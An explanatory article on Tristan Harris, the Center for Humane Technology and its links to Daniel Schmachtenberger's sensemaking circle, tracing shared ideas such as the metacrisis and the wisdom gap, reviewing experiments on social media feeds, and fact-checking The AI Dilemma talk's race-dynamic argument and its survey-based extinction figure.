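# Tristan Harris, the Center for Humane Technology and the sensemaking scene

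## Harris, the Center for Humane Technology and the sensemaking scene

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a San Francisco nonprofit that began by campaigning against the harms of social media and has also campaigned on artificial intelligence since 2023. He has long been publicly associated with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher whom CHT has called his friend and mentor. Schmachtenberger is a leading figure of the sensemaking scene, a loose network of podcasters, writers and community builders that formed around 2015 to 2020. Its members think civilisation is in a crisis that calls for new ways of thinking and cooperating. They use "sensemaking" to mean working out, alone or together, what is going on well enough to act on it.

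### Harris and "time well spent"

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area. His website, *Tristan Harris*, traces his interest in the forces that steer people's attitudes and behaviour to his childhood as a magician. He studied computer science at Stanford and began a master's degree there in human-computer interaction. Before dropping out, he took a class with B. J. Fogg, who ran the university's Persuasive Technology Lab. In 2007 he launched a startup, Apture, which Google bought in 2011. Harris then worked at Google on the email app Inbox and later became a design ethicist there.

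In February 2013 Harris wrote a 141-slide presentation, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", arguing that Google, Apple and Facebook should feel an enormous responsibility for how much time people spent on their phones. He shared it with a small number of coworkers, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually viewed it. At a TEDx event in Brussels in December 2014 he introduced the slogan "Time Well Spent", which he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. It meant that designers should build for what people need and value, and stop measuring success by time spent on the device.

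Harris left Google in December 2015 to work on the campaign full time. He felt that he could change little from inside the company, according to the Voices of VR podcast page *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*. His slogan, "time well spent", spread quickly. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used it to describe what Facebook wanted time on its site to be, and later that year Apple and Google both released tools that let people monitor and limit their phone use. Voices of VR credits Harris's movement with getting these features into both phone systems. The tools did not stop companies from competing for attention, and that competition became the main subject of his next organisation.

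### The Center for Humane Technology

Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded CHT in 2018. Raskin, a designer, devised infinite scroll, which keeps loading new content as a user moves down a page, and later regretted it. He also co-founded the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that uses machine learning to study animal communication.

CHT's original argument is about incentives. A social media company sells advertising, so its income grows with the hours people spend on its product. Those hours are limited, so any time one app gains is taken from another. If one company sends fewer alerts, it loses users and revenue to rivals that don't. Well-meaning designers therefore end up using whatever works, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, as in a slot machine, notifications that interrupt the day, and prompts that play on the wish for approval or the fear of missing something.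 Users can become addicted or polarised without anyone intending it. The World Economic Forum's profile *Tristan Harris* gives the aim of Time Well Spent as transforming the "race for attention" through better incentives and design practices.

This is an example of a race dynamic, in which each competitor gains by moving faster although all would be better off if all slowed down. The argument explains well why rival companies under very different managers built such similar products. It does less to establish how much damage the products do. The claim that holding people's attention makes them lonelier or more extreme needs separate evidence from the claim that companies profit from it.

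CHT has made the second claim too, and has broadened it over time. In San Francisco in 2019, Harris coined the phrase "human downgrading" for a set of harms (addiction, distraction, isolation, polarisation, fake news) that he said reinforced one another. In 2022 he gave a speech on the "wisdom gap", CHT's term for the gap between the complexity of the world's problems and our ability to make sense of them. By then the topic extended well beyond phones. CHT's biography of him, *Tristan Harris*, describes the big platforms as holding dangerous power over "our ability to make sense of the world", wording that would fit a sensemaking podcast.

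The organisation has worked mostly through the media. Harris and Raskin host its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, which began in 2019 and had 10 million downloads by November 2021. Guests have included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, released in September 2020, did far more to make the organisation known. In the film, Harris and other former technology employees explain how platforms profit from holding and shaping attention. Raskin and Fernando also appear. About 38 million households watched it in its first month. Harris also testified before Congress in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In 2022 CHT opened a free online course for people who design technology, which drew about 10,000 participants within months.

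CHT is small for such a visible organization. In the year to June 2025 it had revenue of $5,785,317, expenses of $5,807,076, net assets of just under $6 million and 22 employees, according to Siviq, a site that republishes US tax filings. Daniel Barcay was executive director that year, Harris was president and Raskin was program advisor. CHT paid five contractors more than $100,000 each. Four did communications work, for about $793,000 in total, and the fifth was a law firm hired for "legal & strategy". Earlier filings, collected in ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*, show that CHT's income has been uneven.

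| Year to June | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 2019 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| 2020 | 5.25 | 3.40 |
| 2021 | 3.50 | 3.03 |
| 2022 | 2.33 | 3.36 |
| 2023 | 9.46 | 3.32 |
| 2024 | 3.58 | 6.33 |
| 2025 | 5.79 | 5.81 |

Revenue peaked in the financial year when Harris and Raskin turned to AI, and spending nearly doubled the year after. The new subject may not have brought in the money, because the peak year began in July 2022, eight months before their talk, and the annual totals don't show when the donations arrived.

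### The sensemaking scene

The scene has no headquarters, membership or settled name. *The Liminal Web: A Technological View*, by a forum member writing as JonahW, describes an online network that grew up around a handful of podcasts and YouTube channels: Future Thinkers, Emerge, The Jim Rutt Show, The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom. Rebel Wisdom was for a time the best known of them. David Fuller, a journalist and filmmaker who had worked for the BBC and Channel 4, founded it in London in 2018 with Alexander Beiner. In *A Story to Bind Us*, Beiner wrote that no single story was still strong enough to hold people together, and presented the channel as a search for voices that might supply one. In *TECHNOSOCIAL*, the podcaster Owen Cox (2023) remembered Rebel Wisdom as "the coolest podcast for nerds in town" around 2019, and wondered what had become of Future Thinkers and Emerge.

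The sensemaking scene typically produces recorded conversations, often long ones, between people who assume that each of them holds part of the truth. They try to combine opposing views and consider it bad form to win the argument. Many also meditate or practise "circling", in which members of a group pay close attention to what they are feeling and how they relate to one another. JonahW notes that Covid lockdowns helped the scene, because people stuck at home wanted company and video calls had just become good enough to provide it.

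These habits are also practical, because podcasters gain listeners by appearing on other people's shows, and pleasant guests get invited back. This incentive keeps the tone civil and lets ideas spread quickly through the network, but it also gives hosts little reason to press guests on doubtful claims.

Second Renaissance's *State of Sensemaking 2020*, an early attempt by people in the scene to map it, found a few common commitments in a very mixed field. Groups preferred networks and communal living to individual effort, looked for a deeper cause behind separate social problems, and believed that changing society requires inner development, for instance through meditation. The map is broad enough to include a Buddhist monastery, Extinction Rebellion and Joe Rogan's podcast.

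Game B, which began around 2013 (the 2020 map gives 2014), was a project in the scene to design a new society. This would be a cooperative successor to "Game A", the present order, in which people and states compete for advantage. Second Renaissance classes the project as an online subculture and lists Jim Rutt (host of The Jim Rutt Show), the entrepreneur Jordan Hall, and Schmachtenberger among its people. The founders wanted a society in which nobody has to win at someone else's expense, but they were much clearer about that goal than about how to reach it.

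Outsiders sometimes confuse sensemakers with two neighbouring communities that also worry about civilisation's future. The rationalist community, centred on the website LessWrong, tries to improve thinking through logic, decision theory and the study of cognitive biases. The effective altruism movement uses evidence and calculation to find ways of doing the most good. Both communities argue largely in written posts with long comment threads, while sensemakers prefer talk and put more weight on emotion, the stories people live by and local community. Many sensemakers like theories in which people and whole societies develop through stages, such as the American writer Ken Wilber's Integral Theory, though critics find the stages vague. According to Second Renaissance, effective altruists picture a world with much the same culture as ours and better scores on some measures, while sensemakers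 want the culture itself to change. The communities still overlap, and some rationalists have taken up circling and meditation.

The name "liminal web" comes from the writer Joe Lightfoot, whose essay *The Liminal Web* (2021) mapped what he called a subculture of "sensemakers, meta-theorists & systems poets". He half-seriously suggested that a person has joined once at least thirty percent of the intellectual media they consume comes from it. "Liminal" means on a threshold, and according to a glossary from Second Renaissance, he chose the word because everyone in the space was trying to help a new culture emerge while easing the old one out. Life Itself's *An Overview of Second Renaissance Ecosystem Mapping Efforts* dates the essay to November 2021 and an updated version to April 2023, and found no stated criteria for who belongs on the map. A blogger who reposted the essay on a systems-thinking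 site complained that much on the list was shallow or insincere, and some of it dangerous.

People inside the scene have been wary of the label too. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 096*, guest Michael Garfield spoke of the "so-called liminal web" in which he and Rutt had been "implicated". Lightfoot himself held a "death ritual" for the liminal web with Peter Limberg, who runs The Stoa, and others, hoping it would live on in a less fixed form.

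The scene is loosely defined, so whether CHT belongs to it depends on who is defining it. Second Renaissance did not include CHT among the thirteen groups it profiled in 2020, but its separate directory entry, *Center for Humane Technology*, names Harris and Raskin as key people and includes "metacrisis" and "wisdom gap" among the keywords. So at least some insiders see CHT as related to the scene. But the directory covers so many kinds of organisation that the listing is weak evidence that Harris sees himself as a member.

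A staff member may also link CHT to the scene. CHT's filing for the year to June 2023 lists Stephanie Lepp as executive producer. A Stephanie Lepp, possibly the same person, took part in *What Good Is Conversation*, a podcast episode in which several figures from the scene debated whether the "liminal web" label was useful.

### Daniel Schmachtenberger

Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which, according to Lex Fridman in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, aims to improve public sensemaking and dialogue. Within the scene he is mainly the theorist of the metacrisis, the claim that many global problems are symptoms of the same underlying causes. A remark he made on Facebook in late 2021 illustrates his standing there. He said he wished somebody would make a directory of work on the metacrisis, and a few weeks later Kyle Kowalski, who runs the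 website Sloww, bought a domain name for one. Kowalski launched the directory in February 2022 with more than 100 people and projects, as he recounts in Sloww's *Introducing the Meta-Crisis Meta-Resource*.

He holds no visible post at CHT, and his name does not appear among the directors, officers and best-paid employees in any of its filings from 2018 to 2025. If he has shaped the organisation's thinking, he has done so through public and private conversations.

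### The question and the evidence

How closely connected are Harris and Schmachtenberger? Which ideas do their two camps share? Did *The AI Dilemma*, the talk Harris and Raskin gave in March 2023, bring those ideas into the mainstream debate about AI risk?

Podcast listings, event pages and CHT's own statements can show who met whom, when, and how they described each other. People in this scene often appear on each other's shows, so contact alone proves little. Repeated appearances and explicit acknowledgments of influence are stronger evidence than a single episode.

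Comparing texts can suggest influence, especially when an unusual phrase or a whole chain of reasoning appears first in one side's work and later in the other's. Common ideas are poor evidence of influence. Harris was describing a race for attention well before he turned to AI, and economists and rationalists had long analysed races of the same kind, so both sides may have taken a shared argument from an earlier source. Tracing an idea's origin also doesn't show whether it is true, so the talk's factual claims have to be checked against their sources.

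Audience figures and government invitations can show reach but not persuasion. A view count only records that somebody started a video, and a senator who repeats a line from a talk may have believed it already.

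## Joint appearances with Schmachtenberger and the ideas they share

### The record of contact

Harris and Schmachtenberger were already friends when CHT was new. *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, a transcript on Schmachtenberger's website Civilization Emerging, records his interview with Harris for the podcast Collective Insights. It is undated, but they discuss the Cambridge Analytica scandal as recent news, which suggests 2018. Schmachtenberger introduced Harris as a very good friend and mentioned conversations going back a couple of years. When Schmachtenberger asked what personalised feeds do to people's ability to make sense of the world, Harris replied that sensemaking "becomes totally fractured", and added, "I learned a lot of this speaking with you, Daniel". Harris considered this fracturing more dangerous than addiction or wasted time.

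Harris names both the idea and the person he learned it from, which is unusually specific evidence of influence. For much of the interview, though, Harris was the teacher, explaining how platforms compete for attention while Schmachtenberger asked questions and sometimes played the part of a Facebook spokesman.

Most of their joint appearances came in 2021. On 25 June CHT released episode 36 of *Your Undivided Attention*, with Schmachtenberger as guest. The episode notes, CHT's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), call him "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris" and say future episodes will use his terms. A live follow-up for the show's podcast club, planned for 9 July, featured both men and CHT's executive producer, Stephanie Lepp, according to Civilization Emerging's *YUA Podcast Club*.

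In September the *Wall Street Journal* published the Facebook Files, an investigation of what Facebook knew about its own harms. The pollster Frank Luntz invited Harris and Schmachtenberger to discuss it in a webinar. CHT released the recording on 21 September as *The Facebook Files with Tristan Harris, Frank Luntz, and Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), again calling Schmachtenberger a friend and mentor. In November the two appeared on episode 1736 of Joe Rogan's podcast, which Civilization Emerging's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger* also lists. CHT kept its promise about vocabulary at least once. Its notes to episode 50, with the political scientist Barbara F. Walter, include a question about the "generator functions" of civil war.

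Joe Edelman is one of two other people who connect CHT with the scene. He helped Harris develop "Time Well Spent", the campaign that preceded CHT. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 080*, Jim Rutt says Edelman was one of the original members of Game B in 2013 and calls him a co-founder of what became CHT. CHT's *Team and Board* instead lists him among its founding allies and advisers, as a co-founder of Time Well Spent.

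The other is Zak Stein, a psychologist and philosopher of education who works on editorial matters and strategy for the Consilience Project. He was the guest on CHT's *Attachment Hacking and the Rise of AI Psychosis*, released on 21 January 2026. Stein argues that chatbots exploit the system through which people form bonds with parents, friends and partners. In CHT's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, he says that the dramatic cases of delusion matter less than the many people who may come to prefer intimacy with machines. He has studied dozens of cases, which is enough to describe a pattern but not to show how common it is. His explanation, which involves mirror neurons, is still a hypothesis. CHT introduced him as a researcher and author without mentioning the Consilience Project.

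### Harris on Schmachtenberger's board

Harris appears to be a director of Schmachtenberger's nonprofit, the Civilization Research Institute, though Schmachtenberger has no visible post at CHT. The institute, which runs the Consilience Project, files its taxes as the Civilization Research Initiative. Grantable's *Civilization Research Initiative*, which summarises the 2024 filing, lists Schmachtenberger as president and chief executive, with pay of $242,250, and Tristan Harris as a director. Siviq's *Tristan Harris* lists the same directorship in every tax year from 2021 to 2024, unpaid and at two hours a week. Siviq matches people by name alone, so this could in principle be a different Tristan Harris, but that seems unlikely because the nonprofit is small and Schmachtenberger is a close friend of Harris.

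As a board member, Harris has shared formal responsibility for at least four years for an organisation that develops Schmachtenberger's ideas, so their relationship goes beyond appearing on podcasts together. But two hours a week leaves little time to shape its research, and the filings don't show what he did as a director.

Less evidence suggests that the two organizations share funders. Granted's *Civilization Research Initiative* records about $4.1 million in foundation grants to the institute, including $4 million from the NoVo Foundation in 2022 and 2023. According to Grantable, CHT's largest funders were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the Lavin Family Foundation and the Foundation to Promote Open Society.

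### Schmachtenberger's argument in episode 36

Schmachtenberger begins with problems that get worse when people treat them separately. Protecting elephants without dealing with hunger may send poachers after rarer animals, and fact-checking may deepen polarisation. He infers that many problems are symptoms of one metacrisis and looks for the causes they share. He names three "generator functions", underlying forces that keep producing catastrophic risks:

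- rivalrous dynamics, in which competitors enter arms races or exhaust a common resource;
- the "subsuming of our substrate", in which people use up what they depend on, from the biosphere to their own attention;
- exponential technology, which can be used to make ever better versions of itself.

These three forces can reinforce one another. Rivals adopt a powerful technology because they fear losing to someone who has it, and then use it to extract more from the world they share. Schmachtenberger says that any civilisation that fails to address all three will "inexorably self-terminate".

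The word "inexorably" in that claim holds only if the risk fails to fall fast enough. If the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for a century and less than 1 per cent for five centuries. Any constant risk eventually has the same result. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82 per cent.

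Schmachtenberger expects it to stay high for historical reasons. Before the Second World War, one society could collapse without taking the others with it. The atomic bomb ended that, and the superpowers contained the new danger through the Bretton Woods agreements, the United Nations and mutually assured destruction. He thinks this order no longer works, because more countries have nuclear weapons, smaller groups can obtain other catastrophic weapons, and humanity is reaching ecological limits.

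He sees the world drifting towards one of two "attractors", a mathematical term for states a system tends towards. One is oppression, and his example is China's digital authoritarianism. The other is chaos, which he associates with the failure of Western states to regulate markets. He wants a "third attractor", a stable future that manages catastrophic risk without either. It would depend on a well-educated public supported by humane technology, and on a new cultural enlightenment. The phrase "humane technology" suggests that borrowing went both ways, although CHT wrote the summary and may have supplied its own words. The summary describes the two futures to avoid much more clearly than the institutions that would produce the third.

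### The wisdom gap and the narrow path

The CHT idea closest to this diagnosis is the "wisdom gap" between how complex the world is and how well people understand it. In *What Is Humane Technology?* (2022), CHT argues that persuasive technology widens this gap from both sides. Synthetic media make it harder to find out what is true, while feeds draw people into narrow, polarising accounts of the world.

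Schmachtenberger had made a similar point in the 2018 interview, saying that technology was making people's choices more powerful while damaging the sensemaking that should inform them. An essay from the Consilience Project likewise argues that information is becoming more complex faster than people can learn, and that an open society may not survive this. The idea is older than either organisation, though. CHT opened its own explanation with the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has "paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and God-like technology". Wilson is at least as plausible a source for the basic contrast as Schmachtenberger is.

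Two months after *The AI Dilemma*, Harris applied the gap to AI in *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, an interview with Sara Frueh for *Issues in Science and Technology* (Frueh, 2023). He said the consequences of technology were growing exponentially more complex while institutions and culture fell behind, and that this gap increased existential risk. He argued that society could either slow the technology or speed up its governance. This is a helpful picture of the policy choice, but the exponential curve is a metaphor because Harris gave no measure of complexity or wisdom.

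Harris came closest to episode 36 in a TED talk he gave in Vancouver in April 2025. In *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) said society could "let it rip", spreading AI's power as widely as possible through open models and light regulation. That would probably lead to chaos, including fraud, deepfakes, hacking and dangerous biology. Or society could "lock it down" and leave AI to a few trusted companies or states, which would probably lead to dystopia, with constant surveillance and extreme concentrations of wealth and power. Harris wanted a "narrow path" between the two, with responsibility matching power at every level.

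| | Episode 36 (2021) | TED talk (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First danger | Chaos, from weak regulation | Chaos, from decentralised AI |
| Second danger | Oppression, from digital authoritarianism | Dystopia, from centralised AI |
| Way out | Third attractor | Narrow path |
| Means | An educated public and a cultural enlightenment | Shared knowledge of the risks, liability law, whistleblower protection, limits on surveillance |

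Other writers had made similar arguments. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to restrain. Yuval Noah Harari, who appeared on CHT's podcast shortly before Schmachtenberger, had warned in 2018 that AI could favour tyranny by making central control more efficient. The first generator function also restates ordinary game theory. The prisoner's dilemma and Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" describe people whose individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

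In this case, though, there is also evidence of a direct connection. At the end of the published talk, Harris thanks Chris Eddy and Alex Randall, among others, for background help. The Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists a Christopher Eddy and an Alex Randall on its team. The matching names and Harris's long exposure to the third attractor make it likely that the talk adapted Schmachtenberger's scheme, even if the scheme was not wholly original.

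### Is the metacrisis too broad to test?

The metacrisis idea covers war, ecological damage, addiction, misinformation and AI. If every failure of cooperation counts as evidence for it, and every success counts as a partial fix that will fail later, then no event could count against it. The three generator functions are also broad. People have competed throughout history, so competition alone can't explain why some contests end in disaster while others lower the price of bread.

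A defender can reply that the metacrisis is a way of choosing research questions, like "market failure" in economics. Nobody tests market failure as a single hypothesis, but economists can test whether and why a particular market has failed. Researchers could likewise test Schmachtenberger's narrower claim that solving problems separately tends to move harm elsewhere.

Harris's own examples are a good first test. In the TED talk he cited the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that countries can stop a dangerous course. Neither success required a new civilisation or an end to rivalry. But the Montreal Protocol also gives Schmachtenberger some support, because it shifted part of the harm. Many manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments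 dealt with these through a second narrow agreement in 2016 to phase them down. This record favours regulating one problem at a time, with attention to side effects, over the claim that a civilisation must address all the deeper causes or perish.

CHT's practical work is closer to that approach. Its mission statement on Charity Navigator emphasises legal liability, duties of care and whistleblower protection, which legislators can support without having any view on the third attractor. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a recommended grant of $500,000 to CHT for AI policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk from AI. The Civilization Research Institute, by contrast, advises leaders, experiments with alternative forms of governance and writes papers, some of which it circulates privately,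 according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Civilization Research Institute*.

### Democracy and the epistemic commons

The two organisations agree most closely about public knowledge. The Consilience Project's *Democracy and the Epistemic Commons* argues that a democracy needs a healthy epistemic commons, the shared information, trust and habits of argument on which public decisions depend. CHT recommended the essay to listeners of episode 36, and the P2P Foundation's *Epistemic Commons* dates it to 27 February 2021.

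The argument starts with individuals, who need accurate beliefs to make good decisions. Because nobody can examine all the relevant information, everyone relies on tools and institutions to sort it. A monarchy can get by if the monarch and a few advisers are well informed, but in a democracy the voters choose, so the whole public needs reliable ways to establish facts, weigh forecasts and notice mistakes. Without them, voters may focus on the wrong problems and fail to punish bad leaders, and powerful groups can take control more easily. Voters' consent also means less if they don't understand what they are consenting to.

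The Consilience Project claims that the American commons has broken down. It blames partisan media companies, an elitist university system, propaganda, social media feeds whose workings users can't see, and the collapse of local news. It proposes a cultural movement to rebuild old institutions or create new ones.

The first half of this argument is persuasive and draws openly on John Stuart Mill and the American founders. The historical half is weaker. The essay cites Weimar Germany and the Second Spanish Republic as evidence that democracy fails without the right culture, but both also faced economic crisis and violent enemies. West Germany and Japan after 1945 fit the argument poorly, since both became stable democracies soon after dictatorship, defeat and occupation. The essay also doesn't measure how healthy the commons was in earlier decades, when many citizens had no vote and a few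 broadcasters and newspapers decided what counted as news.

Harris shares the diagnosis, but he told Frueh that social media also destroys trust in institutions, which then lack the legitimacy to regulate it. His example was the Biden administration's Disinformation Governance Board, which closed soon after critics branded it a "Ministry of Truth". He proposed starting with about a hundred representative citizens, who would spend three days with experts on a narrow question, such as how to pay artists whose work trains AI. Their proposal would carry more authority than one from a lobby. He took the model from Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. This is one of the few places where the hope for better collective sensemaking leads to a procedure that a government could try.

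### What experiments on feeds have found

If feeds are breaking up shared reality, changing them should change what people know or how they feel about opponents. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to test this during the 2020 US election, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). For three months, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms, as CHT's account of the attention business would predict. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation on issues, or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party's supporters).

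Brendan Nyhan, Jaime Settle, Emily Thorson and colleagues (2023) tested the "filter bubble" more directly in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. For three months, they showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from politically like-minded sources. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably, and the team could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. In a third study, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues had people leave the platforms for six weeks. Polarisation barely changed. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, though it seemed to reduce knowledge of general news and may also have reduced belief in misinformation.

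These results are evidence against the simple claim that an algorithm quickly turns its users into partisans who believe different facts. They are limited, though, because Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which probably made the ordinary algorithm in the comparison group less harmful than usual.

More recent experiments on X did find political effects. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, built a browser tool that could reorder a feed without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people saw more or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Those who saw more felt colder towards the other party, and those who saw fewer felt warmer, by a little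 over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but the experiment was also short, and it didn't establish whether the effect would last or grow.

*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2026) reports on a seven-week experiment from 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users. Turning the algorithm on for people who had used a chronological feed moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Turning it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This lasting effect may help explain the 2020 results, because those studies turned off an algorithm that people had used for years. Even so, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

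So feeds can influence opinions and hostility, by amounts that depend on the platform and on what the algorithm promotes. The experiments offer much less support for Harris's stronger claim that feeds have split the public into separate realities. They can't rule it out either, because each one changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If feeds reward politicians and journalists for outrage, someone who switches to a calmer feed is still affected by how those politicians and journalists behave.

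## What The AI Dilemma argued and how its claims hold up

### The talk

Harris and Raskin presented *The AI Dilemma* in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) released it as a podcast episode on 24 March. In the episode notes (*The AI Dilemma*, 2023), CHT said it had turned the worries of people inside AI laboratories into "a cohesive story".

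Harris began with a number. Half of AI researchers, he said, believe there is at least a 10 per cent chance that humans go extinct because they can't control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it those odds. Harris and Raskin then set out three rules:

1. A new technology creates a new class of responsibilities. Raskin's example was the legal right to privacy, which nobody needed until mass-produced cameras came on the market.
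2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy.

Harris and Raskin applied the rules first to social media, which Harris called humanity's "first contact" with AI because a fairly simple AI chooses what each user sees. He said humanity lost, and listed addiction, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy among the results. The experiments on feeds support only a weaker version of this claim. Raskin added that tackling these harms one by one would be "whack-a-mole" and would never reach the "generator functions", Schmachtenberger's term.

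The speakers called generative models, which produce text, images and sound, the "second contact". Raskin explained that AI used to consist of separate fields, such as speech recognition and computer vision. The transformer, invented in 2017, let researchers treat images, sound, brain scans and DNA as kinds of language and train similar models on all of them, so an advance in one field helped the others. The speakers named the new models golems, after the clay figures that come to life in Jewish folklore. They expected cloned voices, automated hacking, personalised propaganda and what they called "reality collapse".

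Harris repeated the opening extinction figure near the end of the talk, but he also told the audience that the talk was not about the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI outgrows human control and carries out a badly worded wish with disastrous results. Raskin called that a real but separate concern. The extinction figure made the subject seem more serious, but it didn't support the main argument, which was that companies were releasing poorly understood products too fast. A listener could accept all of that argument while putting the risk of extinction at zero.

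Their proposal was also milder than the opening suggests. They wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models while research continued. Developers would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. Raskin also mentioned checks on who gets access to a model and liability for developers whose models leak and cause harm.

Harris expected the objection that America would then lose to China. He replied that reckless deployment would weaken American society, as he thought social media had, and that a divided country would be more likely to lose. He also argued that the Chinese government considered these models unsafe and kept them from its own public, and that Chinese developers followed American ones closely, so fewer American releases would slow them down too. Raskin pointed to Meta's LLaMA model, which had leaked online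 within days of its release to researchers.

The leak was real, but the other claims about China have not held up well. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie a week after the talk and opened it to the Chinese public that August, with government approval. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. Slower American releases would probably have gained less time than Harris suggested.

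### Does the race have to end in tragedy?

An example shows when the second and third rules hold. Two laboratories each choose whether to go slow or race. If both go slow, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| Lab A | Lab B | Payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs with a shared loss of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Slow | Races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
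| Races | Slow | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In the first version, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. Lab A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if Lab B goes slow, and 1 instead of 0 if B also races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by going slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the three rules well.

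The last column subtracts 2 points from both labs for the damage done whenever either one races. If B goes slow, A now does better by going slow too (3 points instead of 2), so mutual restraint is stable. But if B races, A still does better by racing (−1 instead of −2), so mutual racing is also stable. Each lab wants to hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will.

How confident depends on the size of the shared loss. If the loss is *d*, and *d* is greater than 1, going slow is the better choice when the other lab's chance of going slow is above 1/*d*. A loss of 2 requires a chance above 50 per cent, and a loss of 10 requires only 10 per cent. However large the loss, a lab that is certain its rival will race should race as well, because the damage will happen anyway. (This assumes that one racer does all the damage. If a second racer made things much worse, holding back alone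 could make sense.)

Harris made a similar point in October 2026, in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He said that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to a rival. This holds in the example, where restraint becomes possible when the shared loss exceeds the 1 point gained by racing alone. But the labs also need assurance, such as inspections or a treaty, that the others are holding back.

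Events in 2026 are consistent with this account. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier development, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. Several chief executives called for a slowdown in September, and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The competitors had also come to fear a shared loss, but they still didn't trust one another. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's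 nuclear treaties.

The proposal to slow only deployment would be much easier to monitor than a slowdown in research, because product releases are public. But a lab that stops releasing models can keep building stronger ones in private, so the proposal does little about the danger that the extinction figure refers to.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) responded. It asked a random subset how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10 per cent.

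So Harris's "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. He also left out disempowerment, which could mean humans survive but permanently lose control of their future. Harris used the higher of two results, too. AI Impacts asked another subset about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the median of their 149 answers was 5 per cent. The broader question should have produced the higher number, since it covers every case in the narrower one. AI Impacts suggested the reversal was due to chance, or to people's tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

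The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined the figure in an essay subtitled *Fact-Checking a Widespread Claim* (2023) and objected to drawing a sweeping conclusion from so few answers. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin criticised Harris by name for repeating the figure.

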